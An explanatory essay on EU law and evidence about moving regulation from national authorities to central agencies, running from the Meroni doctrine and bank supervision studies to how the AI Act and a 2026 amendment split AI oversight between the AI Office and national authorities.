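In the 1950s, steelworks in the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the EU, were short of scrap iron. To stop expensive imports from raising the price of all scrap, the Community's executive, the High Authority, made every company that used scrap pay into a fund to even out the cost. For example, if domestic scrap cost 40 a tonne, imported scrap cost 60, and a quarter of all scrap was imported, a levy of 5 on every tonne would cover the extra 20 on each imported tonne. Every company would then in effect pay 45 a tonne.

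Two private bodies in Brussels ran the system and set the rate of the levy. Meroni, a pair of sister steel companies in Italy, complained that large Italian producers dominated these bodies and that the levy hurt smaller firms, according to *Meroni Behind the Scenes* (Patrin, 2021), a study of the court files. Meroni did not pay, and in October 1956 the High Authority ordered it to pay without explaining how it had calculated the sums. The High Authority first argued in its defence that it adopted the private bodies' figures and could not add anything to them.

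This left Meroni with no effective way to challenge the calculation. The High Authority had to give reasons for its decisions and defend them in court, but the private bodies did not. In 1958 the Court annulled both payment orders, ruling that the High Authority could not exempt the private bodies from duties it would have had if it had used the powers itself.

The Court then held that an institution could delegate "clearly defined executive powers" that a court can check against objective criteria. But it could not delegate wide discretion that might allow another body to make "actual economic policy", because that body's choices would then replace the institution's. The Court reasoned that the treaty's balance of powers between institutions protected companies, and that delegating such discretion would weaken this protection. The High Authority had kept a veto over the private bodies' decisions,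 but that was not enough to keep it responsible for them.

Patrin (2021), in *The Court of Justice in the Archives Project*, found that nobody had argued for this test during the proceedings. The Court's adviser, the Advocate General, was mainly concerned that companies should keep their legal protection. Patrin suggests that he would have accepted the delegation if a court could have reviewed how the private bodies set the levy. Treaty changes since the judgment have given companies a right to challenge agencies' binding decisions in court. The Meroni doctrine now matters mainly as a limit on who may make policy.

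In the 1981 *Romano* judgment, the Court added that an administrative commission could not adopt "acts having the force of law". Lawyers generally understood this to mean that agencies could not make general rules, as European Law Blog's *The legal limits to ‘agencification’ in the EU?* (2014) explains.

EU legislators found ways around both judgments. When the EBA and ESMA draft technical standards, EU law strongly limits how far the Commission can change them before adoption. Agencies also issue non-binding guidelines, but regulators that depart from them may have to explain why in public. *Eroding Meroni* (Simoncini, 2025) argues that such arrangements gave agencies considerable power without formally breaking the rules. They also made it harder to tell who was responsible for a decision and how to challenge it.

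### The short-selling judgment

In 2012 the EU gave ESMA the power to restrict or ban short-selling in an emergency. ESMA could impose these measures directly on market participants, and they took priority over national ones. In Case C-270/12, Britain asked the Court to annul the power. Sven Giegold's *Assessment ECJ Case C 270 12 and relevance for the SRM* (2014) sets out Britain's four objections, all of which the Court rejected in January 2014.

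| Britain's objection | The Court's answer |
|---|---|
| ESMA had too much discretion under *Meroni* | Detailed conditions limited its discretion, and courts could review its decisions |
| ESMA could adopt general measures with legal force, contrary to *Romano* | The treaty now expressly allows agencies to adopt general measures |
| The treaty allows only the Commission or, in some cases, the Council to receive such powers | The power was part of a wider set of rules for emergencies that required specialist expertise |
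| Article 114, on harmonising national laws, did not allow decisions about individual firms | Measures under Article 114 can be addressed to firms as well as governments |

The conditions were strict. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-270/12 United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* (2014), ESMA could act only if:

- there was a threat to financial markets or stability with effects across borders;
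- national authorities had not acted, or their measures had not dealt with the threat adequately.

It also had to consider whether its measure would work and avoid disproportionate harm to the markets. Before acting, it had to consult the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the financial system, and notify the national authorities. It had to review the measure at least every three months. The Commission could specify in more detail what counted as a threat.

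The judgment therefore allowed an agency some discretion, but only within limits that a court could check. Brick Court Chambers' *Short selling regulation upheld* (2014) notes that the Court had to stress how narrow the power was to uphold it. The judgment is therefore weaker support for an agency that would exercise broad discretion every day. Simoncini also criticises the Court for continuing to separate technical decisions from political ones. A ban on short-selling is neither purely technical nor purely political, because it requires financial expertise but also favours some investors over others.

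### Why Article 114 matters

Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows the EU to harmonise national laws to create or improve the single market. It does not mention agencies. Parliament and a qualified majority of governments can pass laws under it, so one government cannot block them. A qualified majority is at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population.

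The medicines agency of 1993 had needed every government's agreement. The EU instead used Article 114 or its predecessor, neither of which required unanimity, for the laws that created the chemicals agency, ESMA and AMLA. The Advocate General in the short-selling case thought Article 114 was the wrong basis for ESMA's emergency power, because letting an agency overrule national authorities did not harmonise national laws. He preferred an article that required unanimity, which would have given Britain a veto. The dispute was therefore also about whether a majority of governments could move such a power to an agency against the wishes of the others. *The European Court of Justice selling us short?* criticises the Court for not engaging fully with the Advocate General's arguments.

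According to Bruegel's *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026), moving the Commission's competition cases to an agency would require amending the treaty, but new legislation could transfer the Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act or the AI Act, subject to the Meroni limits.

### Failing banks and the 24-hour decision

Later cases about the Single Resolution Board, the agency that deals with failing banks, tested these limits. In June 2017 the Board decided to sell Banco Popular, a large Spanish bank, to Santander for one euro, and the Commission endorsed the decision the same day. Shareholders and creditors argued that the Board had made the real decision and the Commission had merely approved it.

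A lower EU court ruled in 2022 that investors could challenge the agency's decision directly. It regarded the agency's role as technical and the discretionary choices as the Commission's. The Court of Justice of the European Union overturned this ruling in June 2024 because the technical and discretionary parts of the decision were too closely linked to separate. The agency's plan became binding only when the Commission endorsed it, so the Commission had to defend it in court.

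The Commission has 24 hours to endorse the plan or object to its discretionary parts. It can also ask the Council to object on certain points, such as whether the plan is in the public interest. If either institution objects to the content, the agency normally has eight hours to change the plan.

The legal scholar Merijn Chamon, whom Simoncini cites, pointed out that the High Authority also had an observer with a veto at the Brussels bodies, and this did not make the scrap system lawful. Unlike that observer, the Commission and Council can require changes to the agency's plan as well as reject it. But 24 hours is very little time to form an independent view of a failing bank. The Commission may also rely on the agency's reasons without writing its own, so it can be hard to tell whether the Commission has exercised its own judgement.

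Making the Commission responsible does not guarantee that everyone affected can sue. In *Judgment of the Court (Seventh Chamber)* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the Commission's endorsement did not directly concern Sberbank of Russia, which had brought the case.

In December 2025 the Court was more permissive, upholding the Board's power to decide against a European rescue or restructuring of a failing bank. ABLV, a Latvian bank, lost the ability to make payments in dollars in 2018, after the US Treasury proposed to label it a money-laundering concern. The ECB declared that it was failing, and the Board decided that a European rescue or restructuring was not in the public interest. ABLV argued that the Board had no power to make that decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly Case Law Digest* (2026) explains that the Court disagreed because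 the Board only has to decide that the legal conditions are not met to reject a resolution plan. In doing so, the Board does not choose how to restructure the bank, impose measures or commit money.

The Single Resolution Board welcomed the ruling because it can now make these decisions without another institution's approval. Under the two judgments, an agency can decide on its own not to intervene, but it needs political approval to intervene. The distinction makes legal sense, although a refusal can also cost a bank's owners and creditors a lot of money.

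### Signatures, certificates and a central bank

The Meroni doctrine helps explain why the Commission, rather than the medicines agency, signs drug authorisations. Weighing a drug's benefits against its risks takes discretion. The agency can exercise that discretion in an opinion because the opinion is not legally binding. Since the Commission usually follows the opinion, the doctrine limits the agency's formal powers much more than its influence.

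Aircraft certification is easier to delegate because EASA checks each design against published technical requirements. Its experts still have to use judgement, but a court can compare their decision with those requirements.

Banking supervision was moved under a different legal basis, Article 127(6) of the treaty, which allowed the Council to give the ECB "specific tasks" in supervising banks and some other financial firms. Because the ECB is an institution established by the treaty, governments did not have to fit such broad powers within the limits on agencies. They did need unanimity, including from countries outside the euro, which gave Britain considerable leverage when it demanded safeguards in the EBA's voting rules.

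The treaty also makes the Governing Council, which sets interest rates, the ECB's highest decision-making body, so the supervisory board could not replace it. Instead, the supervisory board drafts decisions, which take effect unless the Governing Council objects. Podgórski, in *An Overview of the Legal Framework of the Banking Union*, attributes the differences between bank supervision and bank resolution to their separate treaty bases. The treaty had no equivalent article for winding up banks, so the EU created the Single Resolution Board under Article 114 and had to involve the Commission and Council in its decisions.

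A commentary on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) calls the use of Article 127(6) a workaround and warns against copying the ECB model in other sectors. It mainly argues that common rules do not always require common enforcement. Copying the model would also be difficult in practice because Article 127(6) covers only financial supervision.

### Five designs compared

The law allows several ways to organise a central body. The table uses the medicines agency, EASA, AMLA, the ECB and the Commission as examples. "EU courts" means the General Court and, on further appeal, the Court of Justice.

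| Design | Who votes | Who pays | Who can dismiss the head | Who hears appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency advises (medicines) | A committee of mainly national experts votes on the opinion; the Commission decides | Drug companies, through fees, and the EU budget | The management board, on a proposal from the Commission | The committee can re-examine its opinion; EU courts review the Commission's decision |
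| Agency certifies (EASA) | No vote on individual certificates; the executive director is responsible | Aviation companies, through fees, and the EU budget | The management board, on a proposal from the Commission | A board of appeal, then EU courts |
| Agency supervises and fines (AMLA) | An executive board of six full-time members | Supervised firms and the EU budget | The Council, for serious misconduct or if the chair no longer meets the conditions for the job | An administrative review board, then EU courts |
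| Central bank with national teams (ECB) | A supervisory board of ECB and national members; the Governing Council can object | Banks, through supervisory fees | For the supervisory board's chair, the Council, on an ECB proposal approved by Parliament | An administrative review board, then EU courts |
| Commission enforces | The commissioners | The EU budget, plus fees from the largest platforms under the Digital Services Act | Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission; its president can make one commissioner resign | EU courts |

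### The network on the board

National regulators remain important in most of these designs. *How national regulatory agencies are integrated within multi-level European governance* (Jordana and Yesilkagit, 2022) examines the boards of 30 EU agencies in 2017. Of the 1,073 members, 720 worked for national public bodies and only 122 for EU institutions. National regulators were more likely to sit on the boards of agencies that gave policy advice or made decisions than on those of agencies with weaker powers.

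These members keep part of the old network working inside the agency. They meet regularly, know one another's problems, and apply their agreements at home. But they can use their votes to protect their own authorities or one another, as supervisors may have done in the Danske case.

The ECB has the same kind of board, with one supervisor from each participating country and at most six other members. National supervisors therefore hold most of the votes even in this highly centralised system. But ECB officials lead the joint teams that draft the decisions, and drafting a decision can matter as much as voting on it.

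Board seats are also an imperfect measure of influence. According to SIEPS (2018), a report from a Swedish institute for European policy, EU agencies depend on both the member states and the EU institutions but seem to lean most towards the Commission.

### Independence and its price

A regulator may avoid cases that would upset politicians if they can easily dismiss its leaders or cut its funding. Bruegel describes two common protections: fixed terms with dismissal only for serious reasons, and fees that the regulator can collect without annual political approval. AMLA has both. The Commission has more reason to weigh enforcement against other aims, because it also proposes laws and negotiates trade agreements.

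However, the same protections make it harder to correct a regulator that acts lawfully but sets poor priorities. Courts can annul an unlawful decision, but they usually cannot order a regulator to investigate the most important risks. A regulator funded by company fees also needs safeguards so that it does not have to please those companies to keep its income. A separate agency may lose touch with the officials who write the law, so they may learn less from its cases.

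The ECB is an extreme case because its independence is set by treaty, so governments can change it only by amending the treaty. That independence was designed to protect interest-rate decisions from politicians. Alexander, in *European Banking Union*, questions whether the same independence suits a bank supervisor, whose decisions can impose losses on particular investors and, if a rescue follows, on taxpayers.

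Parliament has more political control over the Commission, but it can dismiss the Commission only as a whole, which requires a two-thirds majority of the votes cast. It is unlikely to do that over one badly handled investigation.

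## Whether central bodies perform better

Protecting a regulator from political pressure is useful only if it leads to better decisions, and this is hard to measure. The best evidence comes from banking, where supervisors and credit registers hold comparable records on thousands of banks.

### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

Bad loans at European banks fell from more than €1 trillion at the end of 2014, just after the ECB took over supervision, to about €650 billion in June 2018, according to *Banking Supervision, Monetary Policy and Risk-Taking* (Altavilla, Boucinha and colleagues, 2018). ECB supervision can't be credited with the whole fall, because in the same years the ECB also pushed interest rates below zero and bought bonds on a large scale, and the euro area recovered from its debt crisis.

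In most cases, it is hard to tell whether centralising itself improved results. Governments often centralise after a crisis, when results would probably improve anyway, and they tend to change the rules at the same time. The REACH regulation, for example, created the EU's chemicals agency and also made firms responsible for safety data.

Comparing centrally supervised banks with other banks helps to isolate the effect of central supervision. Suppose the share of bad loans falls from 8 to 5 per cent at centrally supervised banks and from 7 to 5 per cent at the others. The first group improved by 3 points, but 2 of those would probably have come without a central supervisor, which leaves an effect of 1 point. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. That is doubtful for the ECB, because it took over supervision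 of the largest banks.

It is also unclear what counts as better performance. A stricter supervisor may prevent bank failures, or it may stop useful lending. Inaction is especially hard to study because, as Bruegel points out, outsiders rarely have the information to prove that an authority should have opened a case.

### Two examiners for the same bank

A state-chartered US bank has both a state supervisor and a federal one, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). A 1994 law meant to reduce red tape led the state and federal supervisors to take turns examining most of these banks, every 12 months or, for smaller banks, every 18. Because the turns follow a fixed schedule, a bank cannot pick the more lenient examiner, and federal examiners are no more likely than state ones to arrive when a bank is in trouble.

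*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) used this rotation to compare about 45,000 examinations of 6,626 banks between 1996 and 2010. Each examination ends with a rating from 1 (few concerns) to 5 (extreme concerns). On average, federal examiners rated the same bank 0.095 points worse than state examiners did, which is equivalent to rating it one point worse in roughly one examination in ten.

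Federal examiners made 62 per cent of all downgrades and 69 per cent of those to a rating of 3 or worse. State examiners made 55 per cent of the upgrades, partly reversing the federal decisions. The gap between federal and state examiners was widest for the quality of a bank's management, on which examiners have the most discretion.

Under federal supervision, banks also reported more bad loans, lower profits and more capital, though these changes were small. The growth rate of their lending did not change. Some banks adjusted their accounts in the six months before a federal examination, so the true gap in ratings may be larger than the measured one.

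Banks with which federal examiners had been much stricter than state examiners were more likely to get into serious trouble later. A one-standard-deviation increase in this gap (a typical difference between banks) was associated with a 40 per cent higher likelihood of such trouble. States with larger gaps also had more bank failures, and the FDIC had to sell failed banks' assets there at bigger discounts. This suggests that state examiners delayed necessary action, rather than that federal examiners were too harsh. However, Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that these links do not prove cause and that the ideal number of failing banks is not zero.

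They also found that after the switch to rotation, ratings became more lenient than those of similar banks whose supervision had not changed. Before the switch, federal examiners had taken part in every round of examinations. Sharing supervision with a lenient partner can therefore weaken a strict supervisor even if its own standards stay the same.

### Why state examiners were more lenient

Agarwal and colleagues tested whether state examiners were protecting the local economy, lacked skill, or were influenced by the banks. The table shows how much the gap between state and federal ratings grew when conditions in a state were one standard deviation worse.

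| Condition in the state | Approximate increase in the gap |
|---|---|
| Higher unemployment | 50% |
| Slower growth in house prices | 20% |
| Less able examiners, judged by how many later found jobs in finance | 25% |
| Less spending on training | 10% |

State examiners were thus most lenient when the local economy was weak, which is when banks are most likely to need a strict supervisor. The examiners' skill also mattered, but the number of examiners per bank made no clear difference. Measures of state corruption did not explain the gap either.

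The gap was smaller in states where many examiners later moved into finance, but it should have been larger there if examiners had been lenient in the hope of a job at a bank. However, the rate of moves into finance is also the measure of examiners' ability, so the benefit of having skilled examiners may have hidden some of this leniency.

At the start of the study, these banks' average assets were between about $95 million and $160 million, far below the ECB's usual threshold of €30 billion. The rotation covered only banks that had received one of the two best ratings at their last examination.

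### German banks under the ECB

A loan's risk weight determines how much capital a bank must hold against it. With a capital requirement of 10 per cent, a €100 million loan with a risk weight of 50 per cent requires €5 million of capital. Large banks calculate many risk weights with their own models, which supervisors must approve. A lenient supervisor can therefore let a bank hold less capital without changing any rule.

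Haselmann, Singla and Vig (2022), in *Supranational Supervision*, studied 43 German banks that used such models. The ECB took over supervision of 29, and national supervisors kept the other 14. The paper uses Germany's credit register from 2008 to 2017 to compare banks from the two groups that lent to the same company at the same time.

After the ECB took over, the risk weights of the banks it supervised rose by 7.1 percentage points relative to those of the other banks. In the example above, this would raise the required capital from €5 million to €5.71 million. The banks' estimates of how likely borrowers were to default also rose, by 4.1 per cent. Actual losses on the loans did not change, which suggests that the supervisor had become stricter rather than the loans riskier.

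The result held when Haselmann and colleagues included only banks with assets below €50 billion, so it does not depend on the largest banks, which may have changed for other reasons. They also found no effect at a false threshold of €15 billion among banks that all stayed under national supervision. Among similar banks under the ECB, risk weights rose more where the supervisory team included fewer Germans.

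Before the ECB took over supervision, large banks reported risk weights 8.2 percentage points lower than small banks did for the same borrowers, even though their loss rates were 0.6 points higher. This advantage then disappeared. National supervisors had not treated troubled banks more gently than healthy ones, so Haselmann and colleagues suspect that the supervisors were too close to the large banks, rather than worried about the local economy. The American study supports the opposite conclusion. The cause matters because better training could improve unskilled supervisors without a move to a central agency, but would do little about supervisors who are too close to the firms.

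### Lost information and shifted risk

The ECB's stricter supervision did not make the banks' models better at distinguishing good borrowers from bad ones. Haselmann and colleagues scored the models on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. After the change in supervision, the score rose from 0.52 to 0.58 at nationally supervised banks but fell from 0.63 to 0.61 at the larger ECB-supervised banks. The larger banks' models were still more accurate, but they missed the improvement seen at the nationally supervised banks.

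ECB-supervised banks also cut their lending by about 10 per cent relative to other banks lending to the same company, and cut it most for risky borrowers. Nationally supervised banks took over some of this lending and almost all the risky corporate bonds. Companies that had relied on ECB-supervised banks then had lower sales, investment and employment than similar companies. Small banks are easier to wind up if they fail, but they may be worse at managing risk, so the effect on the stability of the whole system is uncertain.

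Much of the 10 per cent difference between the two groups may come from growth at the banks the ECB did not supervise. Total lending by the ECB-supervised banks fell only slightly, while the other banks expanded quickly.

Fiordelisi, Ricci and Stentella Lopes (2017), in *The unintended consequences of the launch of the single supervisory mechanism*, also found that banks due to come under ECB supervision cut lending more than other banks around the time of the launch, to shrink their balance sheets and raise their capital ratios. This could be a one-off effect of preparing for a new supervisor rather than a lasting effect of central supervision.

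### Evidence from other countries

Altavilla and colleagues had more than 280 million observations from 15 national credit registers, covering 2012 to 2017. Their 2018 draft excluded four of the countries because of poor data. ECB supervision reduced lending to risky companies in Italy, Spain and Portugal, which had been under severe pressure in the debt crisis, but not in the group of stronger countries that included Germany. The effect was also weaker at banks with many bad loans, where a supervisor would probably most want it.

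The results were similar for banks close to the size threshold. Banks in Romania and the Czech Republic, which the ECB does not supervise, showed no such change. But the change began before November 2014, after the EU had published the rules and the ECB had announced a thorough check of banks' balance sheets. That check may explain part of the effect.

A later version, *Supranational Banking Supervision, Credit Supply and Risk-Taking* (Altavilla, Boucinha and colleagues, 2024), concludes more generally that central supervision tends to reduce risk-taking. It focuses on banks near the threshold by comparing the three smallest ECB-supervised banks in each country with the three largest nationally supervised ones. It links the effect to supervisors' ability, their incentives in dealing with large banks and major employers, and the quality of national institutions. Three of its five authors worked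 at the ECB.

Two other studies support the same conclusion. *Centralised or decentralised banking supervision* examined 746 European banks from 2011 to 2018 and found that those under the ECB reduced their credit risk relative to the rest. Alves, Marques and Silva (2022), in *Transnational banking supervision, distance-to-distress and credit risk*, compared banks under the ECB with similar banks in European countries outside the system. The ECB's banks moved further from distress, meaning it would take a larger shock to endanger them. This comparison avoids the problem of business moving between neighbouring banks, but the countries outside the system also had different economies.

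### What audits and rankings measure

The European Court of Auditors checks EU agencies every year. Its report on 2024 covered 43 agencies, a wider group than the 38 decentralised ones, and found that their accounts were reliable but that problems with public procurement continued (Agence Europe's *European Court of Auditors gives clean bill of health to financial management*). These audits check an agency's accounts and the legality of its spending, so an agency could pass one and still approve a dangerous product.

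The Court's performance audits are more informative. Its 2021 report on money laundering, for instance, found that the EBA's staff had investigated well but that national interests had influenced the board's decisions. Such audits can identify faults in a central body but do not show whether a network would have done better.

Research on independence covers more authorities but measures quality less directly. Bruegel reports that Koop and Hanretty (2018) studied competition authorities in 30 OECD countries, which are mostly wealthy democracies. Larger authorities and those with more formal independence ranked higher for the perceived quality of their work. But perceptions may partly reflect reputation, and countries that grant independence may also have better courts and civil services. Because the study covered national authorities, it concerns independence from politicians rather than centralisation.

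Bruegel cites two other studies of competition authorities, which found that independence had no effect if governments kept control in practice. In utilities and finance, research has found either better regulation or no significant difference. Another study found that US bank regulators were 44.7 per cent less likely to start enforcement action against banks that lobbied them. That is a reason to protect regulators from pressure, but a distant central agency can also be lobbied.

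### Costs of moving the work

A new body takes years to set up. Bruegel expects AMLA to be fully operational about four years after its creation in June 2024, and until then national authorities must keep doing work they know they will lose. Moving an existing team can shorten this period. The chemicals agency started with experts from the Commission's research centre, and the ECB began supervising banks about 28 months after governments agreed to the idea.

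Setting up supervision quickly left the ECB short of staff. Haselmann and colleagues cite a 2016 Court of Auditors report, which found that the ECB had not estimated its staffing needs in detail beforehand. Four months after supervision began, two of its departments asked for 117 more permanent posts. In several teams supervising smaller banks, the ECB supplied only the coordinator and the national authority supplied the rest.

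Borrowing national staff takes people from authorities that still have their own work to do, and it may bring old habits into the new body. When Haselmann and colleagues left out the banks whose teams were mostly national, they found a rise in risk weights of 8.4 percentage points, compared with 7.1 when those banks were included. But national staff bring local knowledge that a central body would otherwise lose. *The architecture of supervision* (2019) lists distance from banks and less specialisation as possible drawbacks of central supervision, to be weighed against economies of scale and a broader view of the banking sector. Mixed teams are a compromise, so the EU cannot expect them to keep all the local knowledge and remove all the local bias.

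A central body's mistake can also affect every country. Suppose that each of 27 national regulators has an independent 10 per cent chance of approving a dangerous product. If each decides only for its own country, the product will reach 2.7 countries on average. If a central regulator with the same error rate decides for all of them, the average is the same, but there is a 10 per cent chance that the product will reach all 27. Regulators that decide separately can also alert one another by disagreeing, as when Britain suspended the sleeping drug Halcion while other countries left it on sale.

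But many EU systems let a product approved in one country be sold in all of them. If each of the 27 regulators had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly approving a dangerous product, and the manufacturer could keep applying until one said yes, the chance of the product reaching every country would be 1 − 0.9²⁷, or about 94 per cent. Real regulators share information and do not err independently, so the true figure would be lower. Still, national licensing prevents one mistake from affecting every country only if other countries can refuse the product, which brings back the duplication that central licensing was meant to remove. EU medicines law compromises by letting a government temporarily suspend a centrally authorised medicine.

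### Licensing, supervision and sanctions

For **licensing**, the evidence favours a central decision when the product and the safety question are the same in every country. A single aircraft design certificate saves repeated work even if the central agency is no better at judging designs. In medicines, the same national experts served both European procedures, and the one with a binding joint decision worked better. These gains are in speed and uniformity, and do not show that centrally licensed products are safer.

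The evidence that central bodies perform better is strongest for supervision. Both the American rotation and the German credit data indicate that a central supervisor is stricter with the same firm, and the German data also show more equal treatment of large and small banks. The case for central supervision is strongest for large firms whose failure would harm other countries. But a central supervisor needs local staff, and someone has to watch the firms it does not supervise, since risky business may move to them.

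There is much less evidence on sanctions. The American evidence covers examiners' ratings and the ECB studies cover capital and lending, so neither compares the fines that central and national authorities would impose for the same breach. The closest case is data protection, where a board of national regulators forced the Irish authority to impose much higher fines. This supports taking the final decision away from the home authority, but the board did so through binding votes, without a central agency. AMLA could provide a better test after 2028, when it begins supervising and fining firms that national authorities supervised before.

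## How the EU divides AI oversight, and what was centralised in 2026

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, gives some companies a national supervisor and others a central one, depending partly on what they make. A general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, can perform many tasks and be built into many products. An AI system is a product that people use, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. Under the Act, the company that develops a model or system is its provider, and an organisation that uses a system in its work is a deployer.

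At first the Act made national authorities responsible for overseeing most AI systems and the European Commission responsible for general-purpose models. In July 2026 the EU gave the Commission oversight of more AI systems, including many that model developers build themselves.

### Three bodies in the 2024 Act

National market surveillance authorities check AI systems on the market, as they already did for products such as toys and lifts. They can demand documents, order a provider to correct a fault, or take a system off the market. The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Some of these are safety components in products that have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Others are used for sensitive purposes listed in the Act, including recruitment, credit scoring and policing.

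The AI Office, part of the Commission, enforces the rules on general-purpose models. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) says the Office has sole authority over them, and CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* notes that only the Commission can fine the models' providers. The European Commission's *Recital 162*, a passage of the Act that explains its aims, justifies central enforcement as making the best use of central expertise. The rules on models were also new, so national regulators had little existing work to lose. Supervision of credit rating agencies had been easy to transfer to ESMA for a similar reason.

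The AI Board has one representative from each member state. It advises, issues recommendations and helps national authorities coordinate, but it cannot give orders to a company or overrule a national authority. The Commission must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion on some questions, such as whether an industry code of practice is adequate, but may still reach a different conclusion. If one national authority objects to another's action against an AI system, the Commission decides whether the action was justified. The Board is therefore weaker than the European Data Protection Board, whose votes forced the Irish regulator to raise its fines.

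The original text of the 2024 Act, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 75 Mutual Assistance, Market Surveillance and Control of General-Purpose AI Systems*, also gave the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over AI systems when the same provider developed both the model and the system. The article did not specify whether national authorities lost their own powers over such systems. The Act's explanation, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 161*, was that central supervision would avoid overlapping responsibilities. But a recital only helps to interpret a law, and CMS expected the limits of the AI Office's powers to be hard to determine in some cases.

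### One recruitment tool, several supervisors

Suppose a firm with 20 employees in Portugal sells a program that reads job applications and ranks the candidates. The program runs on a language model from a large American developer. Recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the firm has to manage the program's risks, test its accuracy and document how it works. A national authority supervises the firm, while the AI Office supervises the model's developer.

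If the American developer builds and sells the same program itself, the AI Office supervises both the model and the program, even though the risks for job applicants are the same. The table shows who supervises the program's provider in these and two related cases.

| Who provides the recruitment tool | Under the 2024 Act | Since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A small firm using another company's model | National authority | National authority |
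| The model's developer | AI Office, with the national role unclear | AI Office only |
| Another company in the developer's group | Probably a national authority | AI Office only |
| A small firm whose tool is part of a very large online platform | National authority | AI Office only |

An employer that uses the tool has duties too, such as having a competent person oversee it. A national authority enforces these duties even when the AI Office supervises the provider, unless the employer belongs to the provider's corporate group. A rejected applicant's complaint could therefore involve both the AI Office, which would examine how the provider designed the tool, and a national authority, which would examine how the employer used it.

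### What the 2026 regulation moved

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) makes the AI Office "exclusively competent" for two groups of AI systems. The first group is systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same provider or from another provider in the same undertaking (broadly, the same corporate group). The second is systems that are, or are part of, very large online platforms or search engines, services the Commission already supervises under the Digital Services Act.

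National authorities keep four kinds of system that would otherwise fall into the group based on a provider's own model:

- systems related to products that have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, machinery and cars;
- systems for critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply and road traffic;
- systems that law enforcement authorities, border authorities or financial institutions provide, to the extent that the Act already gives them a specialised supervisor;
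- systems for the administration of justice.

The European Data Protection Supervisor also remains responsible for AI systems that the EU's own institutions use.

The exception for police, border authorities and banks is narrow because it depends on who provides the system. A bank's financial supervisor remains responsible for a credit-scoring system that the bank builds on its own model, but if a model developer sells the bank a similar system, the AI Office supervises the developer. Recruitment is not among the exceptions. As the regulation is worded, none of the four exceptions applies to systems in very large platforms and search engines.

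The recitals give coherence as the main reason for the transfer. The Commission already supervised the models, so it could examine a model and the product built on it together. For platforms, the recitals also cite their reach and potential to cause large social harms. The AI Office is supposed to start from the risk assessments and audits that platforms carry out under the Digital Services Act. However, officials need the company's consent to use information from a case under one law in a case under the other, which limits the benefit of handling both cases in the Commission.

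### Inspections, fines and refusals to act

The AI Office can demand information, order a company to give it access to an AI system, and require it to keep relevant data. Its officials can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If national law requires a judge's permission for an inspection, the judge may check that the planned measures are not arbitrary or excessive, but may not ask whether the investigation is necessary. National authorities must help the AI Office, and call in the police if a company obstructs an inspection.

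After an investigation, the AI Office sends the company its preliminary findings. The company can offer commitments, which the AI Office can accept and make binding. Otherwise, the AI Office can order changes and impose fines. The maximum fine for most breaches is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and for prohibited practices it is €35 million or 7 per cent. The AI Office can also charge a company up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover for each day it fails to comply. For a company with an annual turnover of €36.5 billion, the maximum would be €5 million a day. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase these penalties.

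National authorities lose the power to act against the provider of a system that the AI Office supervises, even if the office does nothing. They can send the office a reasoned request, which it must answer within four months, but it can decline to investigate if it explains why. The office must notify the national authority before restricting a system on that country's market, but it does not need the authority's consent.

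Exclusive powers prevent two authorities from giving a company conflicting orders, but they also remove a second chance to catch a breach. Suppose the AI Office and a national authority would each fail to act on 30 per cent of serious breaches, independently of each other. If both had the power to act, 9 per cent would go unanswered, compared with 30 per cent if only the AI Office had it. Requests from national authorities should lower that 30 per cent by bringing problems to the office's attention, but they will not help if the office lacks the staff or political will to open a case. The EU's competition rules keep more of a safeguard, because a national authority can pursue a case until the Commission takes it over.

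### How governments changed the proposal

The Commission proposed the transfer in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments meant to make the Act easier to apply. The package also postponed the high-risk duties, which would otherwise have applied from 2 August 2026. National governments therefore had to negotiate the AI Office's powers as part of a law that most of them wanted to pass quickly.

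In February 2026, 21 governments commented on a draft by the Cypriot Council presidency. The comments, collected in the Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), show broad unease about the AI Office's exclusive powers, though Spain did not object to their scope. Germany supported central supervision of the largest platforms and of systems built by developers of the most powerful models. But it objected that the proposal would assign supervisors according to who had developed the model, not how risky the system was. The two versions of the recruitment tool illustrate this problem. Germany also acknowledged that moving supervision to the AI Office could relieve national authorities of some work.

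The Netherlands warned of a gap in oversight if the AI Office declined a case and national authorities had no power to step in. It also expected general-purpose models to become easier for small organisations to develop, which would bring more local systems under the AI Office. Poland expected a similar shift, but because a few large model providers would come to dominate the market. Both could be right, because the rule covers providers of any size that build systems on their own models.

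Austria objected most strongly, arguing that only an independent national authority should supervise AI in policing, migration, border control and the courts, and that the AI Office could not be considered independent of politics. Ireland wanted to wait until the EU could judge whether the division of work under the Digital Services Act had worked. It also feared that the proposal would weaken the principle that a company's home country supervises it. Many technology companies are based in Ireland, so it had more supervisory work to lose than most countries. Italy understood the reasons for the revised text but wanted a clearer definition of "undertaking", and suggested that "group" might be a better term.

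The final law met some of these requests.

| Government | Request in February 2026 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Leave credit scoring and some insurance systems with financial supervisors | Does so only when a financial institution provides the system |
| Netherlands | Limit the AI Office to supervising providers | Does so, except for deployers in the provider's own group |
| Austria | Keep sensitive public uses and all the Act's prohibitions under national supervision | Exempts some public uses but not the prohibitions |
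| Poland | Involve national authorities when the AI Office needs access to public bodies' AI systems | Requires the national authority to assist the AI Office |
| Estonia | Limit the AI Office to cross-border cases | Sets no such limit |
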